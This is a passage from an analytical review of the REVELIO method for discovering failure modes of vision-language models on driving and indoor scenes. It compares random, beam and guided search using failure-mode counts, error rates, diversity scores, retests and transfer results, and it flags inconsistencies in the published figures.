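The last term can represent a cone that is harmless alone and dangerous next to a bus stop. It also increases the number of coefficients for 30 driving concepts from 31 to 1 + 30 + 435 = 466, more than twice the number of sets that REVELIO's whole budget covers. Baptista and Poloczek deal with this by using a *horseshoe prior*, a starting assumption that pulls most coefficients close to zero but lets a few be large. Terms for triples and larger groups are possible too, but they make predictions less accurate when data are scarce, and pairs were an excellent compromise in their tests. Their test problems had 10 to 25 variables, somewhat fewer than REVELIO has concepts.

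Pairwise terms would only partly help REVELIO. If the cone and the bus stop have never appeared together, the data contain nothing about their interaction, and the model assumes there is none. The benefit would come after the search has tested the pair, when BOCS could look for larger sets that contain both without treating every scene with a cone as a likely failure. BOCS would still miss effects that require three concepts at once. *Bayesian Variational Optimization for Combinatorial Spaces* (2020) lists the restriction to low-order interactions as the main limitation of BOCS, and points to COMBO, a 2019 method whose kernel handles higher-order interactions. Given how the RBF kernel performed with the same amount of data, it is not clear that a more flexible model would help REVELIO, and only a direct comparison would show whether pairwise terms are worth adding.

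BOCS also uses Thompson sampling. It draws one set of coefficients and looks for the combination that scores highest under them, after subtracting a penalty λ for each element included. Pairwise terms make that combination hard to find, so Baptista and Poloczek approximate it with semidefinite programming or a randomised local search. *Simulation Based Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses the same pairwise model without this custom step, because it needs only random draws from the model's predictions.

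### Which sets the sampler can choose from

Chaudhary and colleagues write that they "sample unexplored concept combinations guided by the predictive distribution", but they don't say which combinations the sampler compares. This matters a lot with a linear surrogate, because the highest sum comes from including every compatible concept whose drawn weight is positive. Without a limit on the size of a combination or a penalty like the one in BOCS, the sampler would keep proposing scenes crowded with objects.

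The published findings don't fit that description. The appendix lists 80 guided findings across the two domains, and none has more than three concepts. Of the 80 sets listed for beam search, 30 have four or five concepts. The sampler probably worked from a list of small sets, perhaps with a cap of three concepts. There are only 4,525 driving combinations of up to three concepts before the validity rules exclude any, so a program could easily draw a failure rate for each one.

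Short lists of this kind are normal practice. According to *Adaptive Candidate Point Thompson Sampling for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, exact Thompson sampling is generally intractable for Gaussian processes, so programs usually restrict it to a fixed list of candidate points, which covers the space more thinly as the number of dimensions grows. But the list also limits what the search can find. If REVELIO's list included only combinations of up to three concepts, the surrogate phase could never find a failure that needs four, although Chaudhary and colleagues recommend GPTS for discovering compound failure modes. Anyone rebuilding the method from the published description will have to choose their own size limit, which may change the results.

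## Which strategy finds the most failure modes at an equal budget?

On driving scenes, guided search found more failure modes than beam search or random sampling for all eight model configurations that Chaudhary and colleagues tested. On indoor scenes, beam search found the most in six of the eight. There is strong evidence that guided search beats random sampling on driving scenes, but its lead over beam search is less certain because the study reports one run per strategy and configuration. Most indoor runs found so few failure modes that chance could explain the differences between them.

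### The three scores

Chaudhary and colleagues give every run three scores. The *percentage of failure modes* (PFM) is the share of tested concept sets that reach the 60% threshold:

PFM = failure modes found / concept sets tested

The *mean failure rate* (MFR) ignores the threshold and counts individual answers:

MFR = wrong answers / all queries

*Diversity* (Div) measures how different the failure modes are from each other. It is the average Jaccard distance over all pairs of failure modes in a run:

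Div = average of 1 − |C ∩ C′| / |C ∪ C′|

The fraction is the Jaccard similarity from beam search's penalty, so two failure modes with no concept in common have a distance of 1.

Suppose a tester tries ten driving sets with five images each and gets these invented results:

| Concept set | Wrong answers out of 5 | Failure mode? |
|---|---|---|
| Distant debris | 4 | Yes |
| Distant debris, wet road | 5 | Yes |
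| Distant debris, green light | 3 | Yes |
| Cyclist, fog | 3 | Yes |
| Cone | 2 | No |
| Cone, wet road | 1 | No |
| Bus stop; garbage bin; red light; emergency vehicle (four separate sets) | 0 each | No |

Four of the ten sets are failure modes, so PFM is 40%. The model gave 18 wrong answers to 50 queries, so MFR is 36%. The four failure modes form six pairs. The set with only distant debris has a distance of 1/2 from each of the two larger debris sets, and those two have a distance of 2/3 from each other. The cyclist in fog shares nothing with the other three, which adds three distances of 1. The six distances sum to 4.67, so their average, Div, is 0.78.

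### What the scores leave out

PFM counts near-duplicates, like the three sets with distant debris in this example, as separate finds. This affects guided search as well as beam search. The top five guided findings for Gemini 3 Flash at medium thinking are distant debris in the second town and four variants of that scene, with an intersection, a green light, nearby debris or clear weather added.

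A search with a high PFM may still find only a small share of all existing failure modes. Nobody knows how many exist, so this share can only be estimated roughly. The highest PFM in the study is 60.5%, or 121 failure modes, for guided search on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the random run on Haiku, 38% of the sets were failure modes. If that rate held for all 4,525 driving combinations of up to three concepts, there would be about 1,700 failure modes, and guided search would have found 7% of them. The validity rules exclude some of those combinations, but even if they excluded half, the share would rise only to about 14%.

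MFR counts errors in scenes that never become failure modes, such as the cones in the example. A search that finds many mildly confusing scenes can therefore score well on MFR while finding few failure modes. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* uses a similar score, the failure discovery rate, whose denominator includes only valid questions. MFR as Chaudhary and colleagues define it has no such filter, so a wrong answer about a badly drawn kitchen counts in full.

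Div measures the average distance between pairs of failure modes, not how many a search finds. A run with two unrelated failure modes therefore scores a perfect 1.00, higher than a run with thirty that partly overlap. Three runs in the study score exactly 1.00. All three used random sampling, and each found just two failure modes.

### Results on driving scenes

Each cell gives the random, beam and guided scores, in that order. The last row gives their simple means over the eight configurations.

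| Model | PFM (%) | MFR (%) | Div |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 3.5 / 15.5 / 18.5 | 10.7 / 26.9 / 33.1 | 0.89 / 0.73 / 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 1.0 / 12.5 / 16.0 | 7.8 / 25.3 / 29.6 | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 1.5 / 6.5 / 10.5 | 9.5 / 18.0 / 22.8 | 0.85 / 0.68 / 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 1.5 / 6.0 / 9.0 | 7.4 / 17.4 / 21.2 | 0.87 / 0.69 / 0.67 |
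| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0 / 24.0 / 27.0 | 17.3 / 33.3 / 38.5 | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 / 48.0 / 60.5 | 45.1 / 59.6 / 71.1 | 0.91 / 0.86 / 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0 / 41.0 / 51.5 | 41.5 / 54.4 / 61.6 | 0.92 / 0.85 / 0.88 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27.5 / 42.0 / 52.5 | 37.1 / 56.3 / 63.5 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.90 |
| Average | 13.6 / 24.4 / 30.7 | 22.1 / 36.4 / 42.7 | 0.91 / 0.77 / 0.80 |

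Guided search ranks first, beam search second and random sampling last in every row, for both PFM and MFR. Over the eight runs, each strategy had a budget of 1,600 sets. Guided search found 491 failure modes, beam search 391 and random sampling 218.

Guided search's relative gain over random sampling depends heavily on the model. On the four Gemini settings and Sonnet, random sampling found 25 failure modes in 1,000 sets, and guided search found 162, more than six times as many. Haiku, Qwen and GLM fail so often that random sampling found 193 in 600 sets. Guided search found 329 on these models, 1.7 times as many.

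Guided search still found 41 to 50 more failure modes than random sampling on each of the three weaker models, about as many extra as on Sonnet (44) and more than on any Gemini setting (15 to 30). The ratio is small for these models because random sampling already finds many failure modes. On Haiku, 38% of random sets are failure modes, so even a perfect search could find only 2.6 times as many.

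Guided search steered Haiku into scenes where it did slightly worse than guessing. Its MFR over the whole run of 1,000 queries was 71.1%, compared with the 67% that guessing would produce.

Guided search and beam search also show more clearly than random sampling how Gemini's results change with more thinking. Guided search's PFM falls from 18.5% at minimal thinking to 9.0% at high, and beam search's falls from 15.5% to 6.0%. The random runs found 7, 2, 3 and 3 failure modes at the four thinking levels, too few to show a trend after the initial drop. The two searches give a tester more failures to work with when comparing two versions of a model, although their percentages don't estimate how common failures are.

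### The "3-5x" claim

Chaudhary and colleagues write that REVELIO finds "on average, a 3-5x higher number of failure modes" than random search. They don't say how they calculated the average, and the size of the difference depends on the method.

| Driving scenes, compared with random sampling | Beam search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Total failure modes found, as a ratio | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Average of the eight separate ratios | 4.3 | 5.6 |
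| Range of the eight ratios | 1.3 to 12.5 | 1.6 to 16 |

The average of the ratios favors guided search more than the other figure does, but it depends on very small counts. The ratio of 16 comes from Gemini at low thinking, where guided search found 32 failure modes and random sampling found two. If random sampling had found one more, the ratio would have been about 11.

Among the driving configurations, the five Gemini and Sonnet guided ratios range from 5.3 to 16 and the other three from 1.6 to 1.9, so none falls between 3 and 5. A short random run on the model being tested would give a better forecast. If that run finds almost no failures, the driving results suggest that a search could find at least five times as many. If a third of the random sets fail, the tester can expect a search to find less than twice as many.

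### Results on indoor scenes

The indoor table uses the same order, with beam percentages rounded to one decimal place. A dash means the run found fewer than two failure modes, so Div has no value. The averages exclude those runs.

| Model | PFM (%) | MFR (%) | Div |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 1.5 / 2.6 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 12.1 / 5.0 | 0.83 / 0.43 / 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 1.0 / 2.1 / 0.5 | 1.8 / 7.6 / 1.8 | 1.00 / 0.36 / – |
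| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 0.5 / 13.2 / 4.5 | 1.8 / 19.0 / 7.8 | – / 0.51 / 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 1.5 / 3.6 / 1.0 | 2.5 / 5.7 / 3.4 | 0.92 / 0.39 / 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 / 8.4 / 5.5 | 0.7 / 11.3 / 7.4 | – / 0.49 / 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 / 2.6 / 3.5 | 2.2 / 8.0 / 8.3 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.5 / 4.4 / 1.5 | 0.9 / 7.5 / 3.5 | – / 0.46 / 0.39 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.0 / 6.1 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 8.7 / 3.3 | – / 0.40 / 0.50 |
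| Average | 0.75 / 5.4 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 10.0 / 5.1 | 0.94 / 0.46 / 0.66 |

Beam search has the highest PFM on every model except Haiku and Gemini at minimal thinking, and the highest MFR on every model except Haiku. One likely reason is that the surrogate learns less from scenes where the question keeps changing.

Chaudhary and colleagues state that their two algorithms have "significantly higher PFM and MFR across all models" than random sampling. For guided search indoors, this is wrong on Gemini at low and high thinking. Random sampling has the higher PFM at both settings, and the two strategies have the same MFR at low thinking. The differences in PFM are only one failure mode against two and two against three, so they don't show that guided search is worse in these cases, but they don't suggest that it is better either.

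Most of the indoor comparisons involve a handful of sets. Guided search found 41 failure modes across all eight runs, and random sampling found 12. Most of guided search's lead comes from Gemini at medium thinking (9 against 1), Sonnet (11 against 0) and Haiku (7 against 2).

PFM and MFR can diverge widely. On Gemini at minimal thinking, beam search has a lower PFM than guided search but an MFR more than twice as high. Its published percentages correspond to 5 failure modes and 117 wrong answers. Five failure modes can account for at most 25 wrong answers, so at least 92 came from scenes that failed too seldom to count as failure modes. A tester would prefer the guided run for finding repeatable failures and the beam run for collecting individual mistakes.

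### Unequal numbers of tested sets

If a run tests 200 sets, its PFM must be a multiple of 0.5%. All the driving figures are, and so are the indoor figures for random sampling and guided search, but none of the eight indoor beam search figures is. For example, the indoor beam search figure for Gemini at low thinking is 2.09%, which would be 4.18 sets out of 200.

Gemini's PFM and MFR at medium thinking fit only a total of 174 sets, and four of the other indoor beam runs also have just one total that fits:

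| Indoor beam run | Sets tested | Failure modes | Guided search's failure modes, out of 200 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, minimal | 193 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini, low | 191 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini, medium | 174 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 167 | 14 | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 183 | 8 | 3 |

The figures for Haiku, GLM and Gemini at high thinking are consistent with more than one total, but not with 200. So the indoor comparison is not quite at an equal budget, unless the researchers spent the full budget and then dropped some results.

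The smaller denominators make beam search look somewhat better on PFM. On Sonnet, for example, beam search leads by 8.4% to 5.5% on PFM, but by only 14 to 11 in the number of failure modes found. If the missing sets counted as tests that found nothing, beam search's average PFM would drop from 5.4% to between 4% and 5%. That would still be well above guided search's 2.6%, and no ranking in the table would change. If beam search did stop early, it found more failure modes with fewer queries, which would count in its favour.

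The paper also gives two different PFMs for each of two indoor runs, beam search and guided search with Gemini at medium thinking. In the main comparison, they are 13.22% for beam search and 4.5% for guided search. In the tests of other settings, they are 24.7% and 10.0%, which would be 43 failure modes out of 174 sets and 20 out of 200. The MFRs match in both places, so the answers are probably the same and only the rule for counting a failure mode differs.

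The paper uses both "at least" and "more than" 60%, which could explain the difference, but the published totals would also fit a switch between two and three wrong answers out of five. Beam search finds more than twice as many failure modes as guided search under either count. The absolute level of the indoor PFMs is much less certain, and so is any comparison with the driving figures, which don't have this discrepancy.

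### Does random sampling find more varied failures?

On driving scenes, random sampling has the highest diversity score (Div) in all eight configurations, averaging 0.91 against 0.80 for guided search and 0.77 for beam search. Chaudhary and colleagues still call the diversity of beam search and guided search "comparable" with that of random sampling.

If every failure mode were a pair of concepts, two pairs that shared one concept would have a distance of 2/3. An average distance of 0.91 would then mean that about three in ten comparisons involve a shared concept, compared with six in ten at 0.80 and seven in ten at 0.77.

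The gap in Div between guided search and random sampling is smallest where Div is most reliable. On Haiku, Qwen and GLM, every strategy found at least 55 failure modes, and guided search scores only 0.03 to 0.04 below random sampling, so it is fair to call the two comparable. On Gemini and Sonnet, guided search scores 0.09 to 0.24 below, but random sampling's scores there are based on only two to ten failure modes. A small count makes the average less precise but doesn't push it up. Random sampling's lead in every row therefore still suggests that it finds more varied failure modes, as would be expected from a method with independent draws.

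For most testers, the difference in the number of failure modes found will matter more than the difference in their variety. On Gemini at low thinking, random sampling finds two failure modes with a variety score of 1.00, while guided search finds 32 with a score of 0.76. The 32 are more alike on average, but they almost certainly cover more kinds of failure.

Guided search has a higher Div than beam search in six of the eight driving configurations, ties on Sonnet and is slightly lower on Gemini at high thinking. The published top-five lists don't show this advantage. If we count a set as redundant when it contains another set from the same list, beam search has 31 non-redundant driving findings out of 40 and guided search has 29. Five findings per run are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the difference between a Div of 0.77 and 0.80 matters little in practice.

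Indoors, beam search has an average Div of 0.46, against 0.66 for guided search and 0.94 for the four random runs that have a value, so "comparable" doesn't describe beam search there. Part of the gap comes from beam search's larger concept sets, since two five-concept sets that share four concepts have a distance of only 1/3. Guided search can also produce clusters of similar failure modes. Its three for Qwen have a Div of 0.39, which exactly matches the value for three of its listed findings: a running child near a knife block, and the same scene with scissors or a loose cord instead.

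Overlap among its findings weakens beam search's biggest indoor win. On Gemini at medium thinking, it found 23 failure modes to guided search's nine, but all five of beam search's top findings contain a tipped glass and a barefoot child. The two descriptions also conflict. The glass has "water visibly pooled on the floor", while the child stands on a "clean dry kitchen floor, no hazards nearby". Some of these failures may therefore come from contradictory instructions to the image generator. Four of guided search's top five findings contain the same combination, so the problem affects both strategies, but beam search may have counted that combination more often.

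### How much a single run can show

Chaudhary and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for this comparison, so the paper doesn't show how much the counts would differ in a second run. They would differ because each image has random surroundings, the model's answers may vary, and guided search also uses random Thompson draws.

If each run is treated as 200 independent tests, a rough approximation, then in every configuration guided search's lead over random sampling on driving scenes is far too large to be luck. Its lead over beam search is 6 to 8 failure modes on each Gemini setting and on Sonnet, or 0.7 to 1.4 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. On Haiku, Qwen and GLM the lead is 21 to 25 failure modes, or 2.1 to 2.5 standard errors. The real uncertainty may be larger because the sets in a search are not independent, and one lucky early result can determine where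 the next hundred queries go.

Guided search's lead over beam search in all eight configurations is better evidence than any single row. If the two were equally good, one of them would lead in all eight only about once in 128 times. But four of the eight configurations use the same Gemini model. Counting Gemini once leaves five models, and one search would lead on all five by chance about once in 16 times. So guided search probably finds more failure modes than beam search on these driving scenes, but how many more is uncertain.

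By the same rough check, only two indoor gaps between beam and guided search are hard to attribute to chance, those on Gemini at medium thinking and on GLM. But GLM's random-sampling figures are inconsistent, with an MFR of 0.9% (9 wrong answers in 1,000) in the main comparison and 4.1% in the test of whether failures transfer between models. If the second figure is right, guided search's 3.3% would be below random sampling. Qwen's random-sampling figures for driving also disagree, though there the lower figure would make guided search's advantage larger.

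The driving diversity scores contain a smaller inconsistency. Random sampling found three failure modes for Gemini at medium thinking and three at high thinking, but no three of the five random sets listed for either setting produce the published Div of 0.85 or 0.87. The lists and scores may come from different runs.

An earlier preprint by Chaudhary and colleagues makes the same "3-5x" claim and has the same numbers throughout the comparison as the later version, so it is not a second measurement. The abstract in ICML's listing, *Discovering Interpretable Failure Modes of Vision Language Models*, contains no numerical results. At least part of the work could be repeated fairly quickly, since four more runs of each search on one model and one domain would take about 28 hours at three to four hours per experiment.

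Google and Anthropic have released newer models since the paper appeared in May 2026, but nobody appears to have published the same comparison on them. If those models fail less often on driving scenes, the Gemini and Sonnet results suggest that searching would still find several times as many failure modes as random sampling. But on indoor scenes, where random sampling found failures in at most 1.5% of sets for every model, guided search did not reliably do better.

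## Do the failures found hold up when they are tested again?

Chaudhary and colleagues retested the ten highest-rated concept sets from every run, trying each on 20 new images. On driving scenes, nearly all the failures from beam search and guided search recurred. On indoor scenes, many did not. Beam search had reported more failures indoors, but those from guided search held up better.

### Why five images are few

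A set counts as a failure mode if at least three of its five answers are wrong. If the images are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| True failure rate | At least 3 of 5 wrong | All 5 wrong | At least 12 of 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 40% | 32% | 1% | 6% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% | 60% |
| 80% | 94% | 33% | 99% |

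The last column applies the same 60% threshold to 20 images. With that many images, sets far from the threshold are almost always classified correctly, but sets close to it can still be misclassified.

The usual error bars understate the uncertainty when there are only five images. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on the central limit theorem, which treat an average as normally distributed, fail on small samples. If all five answers are wrong, for instance, the standard formula gives a failure rate of 100% with no uncertainty. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found the Wilson interval to be one of the two best for small yes-or-no samples. For five wrong answers out of five, the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%, so even that result doesn't quite establish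 a failure rate of 60%. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

### Why the highest estimates tend to fall

A failure rate estimated from five images is unbiased if the tester picked the set in advance, but it tends to be too high if the tester picked the set because of its high estimate. Suppose all 200 sets in a run had a true failure rate of 20%. About 12 of them would still reach the 60% threshold by luck, enough to fill the top ten. On new images from those ten sets, the model would fail about 20% of the time.

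This effect is known as the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, defines it as the gap between a selected option's estimate and its true mean. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the size of the gap for whichever of several candidates has the best measured result. The gap is larger when noise accounts for more of the differences between candidates. If most candidates are bad, accepting only those that look good makes it larger still. A search that tests mostly harmless scenes against a 60% threshold is a similar case.

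The winner's curse affects the estimated failure rates of the highest-rated sets more than the choice of which sets to examine. *Valuing Winners* points out that uncorrected estimates should work well for someone who only wants to pick the option with the best true outcome. Likewise, a developer can sensibly start with the highest-rated sets, but needs new images before quoting a failure rate for them.

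Luck could explain much of some published counts of failing sets. In the random driving run on Gemini 3 Flash at medium thinking, 9.5% of the answers were wrong. If every set had that failure rate, about 1.5 of the 200 would still reach the threshold by chance, and the run reported three. In the guided run, 22.8% of the answers were wrong, so the same calculation predicts about 16 sets, and the run reported 21. The sets surely differ in failure rate, but these counts alone are weak evidence of that. The retest is much stronger evidence, because guided search's top ten sets failed 96% of the time on new images, compared with the roughly 23% expected if all sets had the same failure rate.

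### The retest on driving scenes

If more than ten sets in a run tied for the highest estimated failure rate, Chaudhary and colleagues drew ten of them at random for the retest. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) apply a similar standard to groups of failures: the model should also fail often on new images that match a group's description. They warn that automatic methods, which cluster the errors in a fixed test set, can produce groups that overfit to a few mistakes.

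Testing ten sets of 20 images takes 200 queries beyond the 1,000-query search budget. *VLTest* (2026), a study of VLM failures involving image and text jointly, scores methods by confirmed failures per 1,000 calls, while REVELIO's percentage of failure modes (PFM) counts unconfirmed ones.

The table gives the average retest failure rate of the ten sets, in percent, and the standard deviation.

| Driving | Random | Beam | Guided |
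|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 82.0 ± 16.6 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 56.0 ± 15.0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 48.5 ± 13.3 | 78.0 ± 16.6 | 96.0 ± 7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 51.0 ± 15.1 | 74.0 ± 13.1 | 94.0 ± 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5 ± 14.5 | 94.5 ± 8.5 | 98.0 ± 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0 ± 11.5 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.5 ± 15.5 | 99.5 ± 2.5 | 100 ± 0 |
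| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 80.0 ± 13.5 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Average | 67 | 93 | 98.5 |

Guided search is best or tied for best in every row. Nearly all of its lead over beam search comes from Gemini at medium and high thinking. In those two runs, beam search found only 13 and 12 failure modes, so its top ten included most of them, while guided search's top ten were drawn from 21 and 18. Part of the gap therefore reflects the number of failure modes each search found rather than their typical strength.

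Random sampling is at a greater disadvantage for the same reason. On Gemini at low thinking it found only two failure modes, so eight of its "top ten" were already below the threshold before the retest. Across the four Gemini settings and Sonnet, only 25 of the 50 random sets in the retest had originally counted as failure modes, so the low retest rates for these models partly repeat the PFM result.

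The comparison is fairer on Haiku, Qwen and GLM, because random sampling found at least 55 failure modes on each model. Its top ten still averaged 76.5% on the retest, compared with 99.8% for beam search and 100% for guided search. The best failures it finds are therefore weaker, even when it has many to choose from.

The ten retested sets are not all independent discoveries, though. Guided search's top five for Gemini at medium thinking are versions of one scene, so the 96% may largely come from retesting a single weakness.

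Chaudhary and colleagues also count how many of the ten sets failed at least 80% of the time, and two of the driving counts contradict the averages. For beam search on Qwen, the count is nine. The tenth set must then be below 80%, so the average should be below 98%, but the published average is 99.5%. For beam search on Sonnet, the count is seven, so the average should be below 94%, but the published average is 94.5%. Correcting either figure would leave guided search ahead.

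### The retest on indoor scenes

| Indoor | Random | Beam | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 30.0 ± 32.0 | 24.5 ± 23.5 | 39.5 ± 18.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 27.5 ± 32.8 | 39.5 ± 35.7 | 26.5 ± 27.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 18.5 ± 28.0 | 51.5 ± 43.0 | 75.0 ± 18.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 22.5 ± 33.6 | 25.5 ± 19.2 | 43.5 ± 30.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5 ± 20.5 | 2.2 ± 3.8 | 74.5 ± 38.0 |
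| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.5 ± 22.3 | 49.0 ± 24.7 | 59.0 ± 29.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 12.0 ± 22.2 | 33.5 ± 31.9 | 42.0 ± 34.7 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 4.0 ± 4.4 | 17.0 ± 34.7 | 42.5 ± 41.4 |
| Average | 19 | 30 | 50 |

Beam search had about twice the PFM of guided search indoors, but guided search had the higher retest rate in seven of the eight rows. Of the 80 sets retested for each strategy, 26 from guided search failed at least 80% of the time, compared with 10 from beam search and 5 from random sampling. Although beam search initially found 23 failure modes on Gemini at medium thinking and guided search found nine, four of the ten sets retested from beam search and five of the ten from guided search failed at least 80% of the time.

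The retest puts guided search at a disadvantage. It found fewer than ten failure modes in every indoor run except the one on Sonnet, so about half of its 80 retested sets had never reached the threshold. Beam search still did worse, even though more of its sets had reached the threshold. Guided search loses only one row, Gemini at low thinking, where it had found a single failure mode and the other nine sets were added to make up the ten.

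Some of those weaker-looking sets failed often on the retest. On GLM, guided search had reported two failure modes, but three of its ten sets failed at least 80% of the time when retested, so at least one of the three had missed the threshold on its first five images.

The indoor spreads are also much wider than the driving ones, because some sets failed on almost every new image and others on almost none. With only ten sets per cell, the gap between guided search and beam search reaches two standard errors only on Sonnet. The evidence for guided search indoors comes from the pattern across rows, and four of those rows are for the same Gemini model.

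### Two results that selection cannot explain

The Sonnet gap, 74.5% against 2.2%, is too large for the winner's curse alone to explain. A set with a true failure rate of 2% has less than a one in 10,000 chance of getting three wrong answers out of five, yet beam search reported 14 sets with that result on Sonnet in one run.

The two searches had also found nearly the same failures. Four of the five top sets listed for Sonnet are the same in both searches, and all four combine an upright glass with a toddler or a running child. If ten sets average 2.2%, the failure rates of any four add up to at most about 22%. With those four in its top ten, guided search could average no more than about 62%, even if the other six failed every time. So either the retests left out some of the shared sets, the conditions differed, or one of the figures is wrong.

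The beam figure is more doubtful. Chaudhary and colleagues report elsewhere that an upright glass, a standing toddler and a closed cabinet made every model they tried fail at least 65% of the time. That set comes first in beam search's list for Sonnet. The published average of 2.17% is also impossible, because ten sets of 20 images each can only give multiples of 0.5%. It is close to the 2.3% that Sonnet scored on beam sets found for Gemini, so two experiments may have been mixed up, though this is a guess.

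Beam search's 17% on GLM is also hard to explain. All ten sets had reached the threshold during the search, but the average and spread in the retest fit two sets that failed most of the time and eight that hardly ever failed. A set with a true failure rate of 5% reaches the threshold about once in 860 tries, so luck cannot explain eight such sets in one run. Perhaps the five images in the search weren't independent, for example because the program reused a picture. The image generator or the safety rules may also have changed before the retest.

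Without Sonnet and GLM, the indoor averages are 37% for beam search and 48% for guided search. Guided search's indoor failures are probably still more repeatable, but the margin is about half that in the full table.

Some of the indoor failures that recurred may also be labeling errors, which new images can't expose.

### Do the failures carry over to other models?

Chaudhary and colleagues also tested other models on the top ten sets that each search had found for Gemini at medium thinking, again with 20 images per set. The table gives each model's failure rate in percent on random sets, Gemini's beam sets and Gemini's guided sets, in that order.

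| Model | Driving | Indoor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 / 70.0 / 76.0 | 0.7 / 2.3 / 30.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.8 / 66.3 / 86.0 | 0.9 / 2.3 / 17.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 37.7 / 72.0 / 84.0 | 4.1 / 0.0 / 8.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1 / 90.5 / 88.0 | 2.2 / 1.1 / 28.0 |
| Average | 31.7 / 74.7 / 83.5 | 2.0 / 1.4 / 21.0 |

On driving scenes, the inputs that made Gemini fail usually made the other models fail too. For example, a distant cone on a wet road made every model fail at least half the time. A tester with a new model could therefore start with known failures from another one, using 200 queries instead of 1,000. A new search still finds stronger failures: the sets that guided search found for these four models themselves averaged 99.5% on the retest, compared with 83.5% for the sets taken from Gemini.

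In the indoor tests, only the sets found by guided search transferred to other models. Chaudhary and colleagues write that the transferred sets "consistently" raise failure rates above random exploration, but the beam search sets produced lower failure rates than random ones on both GLM and Haiku. This may be partly because Gemini's top beam search sets contained conflicting scene descriptions.

The paper's table also has a row for Gemini itself, and its indoor figures look like a mistake. They are 19% for beam search and 7.8% for guided search, which match the share of wrong answers over the whole search runs. The retest rates for the same top tens are 51.5% for beam search and 75% for guided search. The driving figures in that row, 78% and 96%, do match the retest. A reader who relied on the indoor figures would conclude that beam search found Gemini's stronger indoor failures, but guided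 search had the higher rate in the retest.

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) also suggests that VLMs share weaknesses. It sorted the errors of several VLMs on a set of image questions into 12 types, such as counting and spatial relations, and found that frontier models largely share these types. But in REVELIO the models also share the prompt and the labels. If the prompt describes a distant obstacle in the lane poorly, several models may give the same understandable answer and be marked wrong, and the failure will appear to transfer.

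## Why does guided search tend to find stronger failures?

On driving scenes, guided search most likely finds stronger failures because the surrogate identifies concepts that tend to accompany errors and then proposes more scenes containing them. Chaudhary and colleagues give a broader explanation. They call beam search "inherently greedy" and expect it to miss failures outside its best paths, whereas the surrogate can search anywhere. Their experiments don't separate the possible causes, so any more specific explanation is an inference from the published results.

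In the driving results, nearly all of guided search's retest lead over beam search comes from two runs, Gemini 3 Flash at medium and high thinking. All ten of guided search's listed findings in those runs (five per run) take place in Town02, the second of the two simulated towns, and nine include distant debris. None of beam search's ten listed findings is in Town02. Beam search may have found a Town02 scene too, but none reached its top five in either run.

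### Pooling results from overlapping scenes

A chance run of wrong answers misleads beam search more than guided search. Beam search may go on to extend a harmless set, while guided search uses a surrogate that considers the result together with every other result involving the same concepts. Suppose ten sets with a cone each failed 20% of the time, and an eleventh fails 80% of the time by chance. The average for scenes with a cone rises only from 20% to about 25%, and the surrogate's estimate moves in a similar way.

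Rohatgi and colleagues show how such errors can build up when a method adds to a draft without ever revising it. In one of their examples, the scoring program slightly overrates drafts that end in a particular letter, and the error in the finished texts grows with the square root of their length. The example uses a sampling method rather than beam search, and REVELIO's sets have at most five concepts, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

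The winner's curse still affects the final lists from both searches, because Chaudhary and colleagues chose the sets to retest by their measured failure rates on five images, not by the surrogate's predictions. Pooling can therefore raise the retest rates only by leading the search to test more sets whose true failure rates are high.

That effect can be large. Suppose bad sets fail 90% of the time and all others 20%:

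| Share of tested sets that are bad | Share of reported failure modes that are bad | Average failure rate of reported failure modes on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 53% |
| 20% | 81% | 77% |

A search that picks better candidates therefore finds more failure modes, and they are stronger on average. The kernel comparison fits this explanation, since the RBF surrogate shares information less widely than the linear one and found fewer driving failure modes.

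A tester could check how much the protection against luck matters by giving both searches 20 images for each of their 200 sets and ignoring the extra queries. If guided search leads mainly because lucky results affect it less, most of its lead should disappear.

### Staying close to known failures

Once the surrogate gives Town02 and distant debris high weights, combining them with almost any harmless third concept produces another likely failure. The top ten then fills with versions of one severe weakness, which raises the average retest rate.

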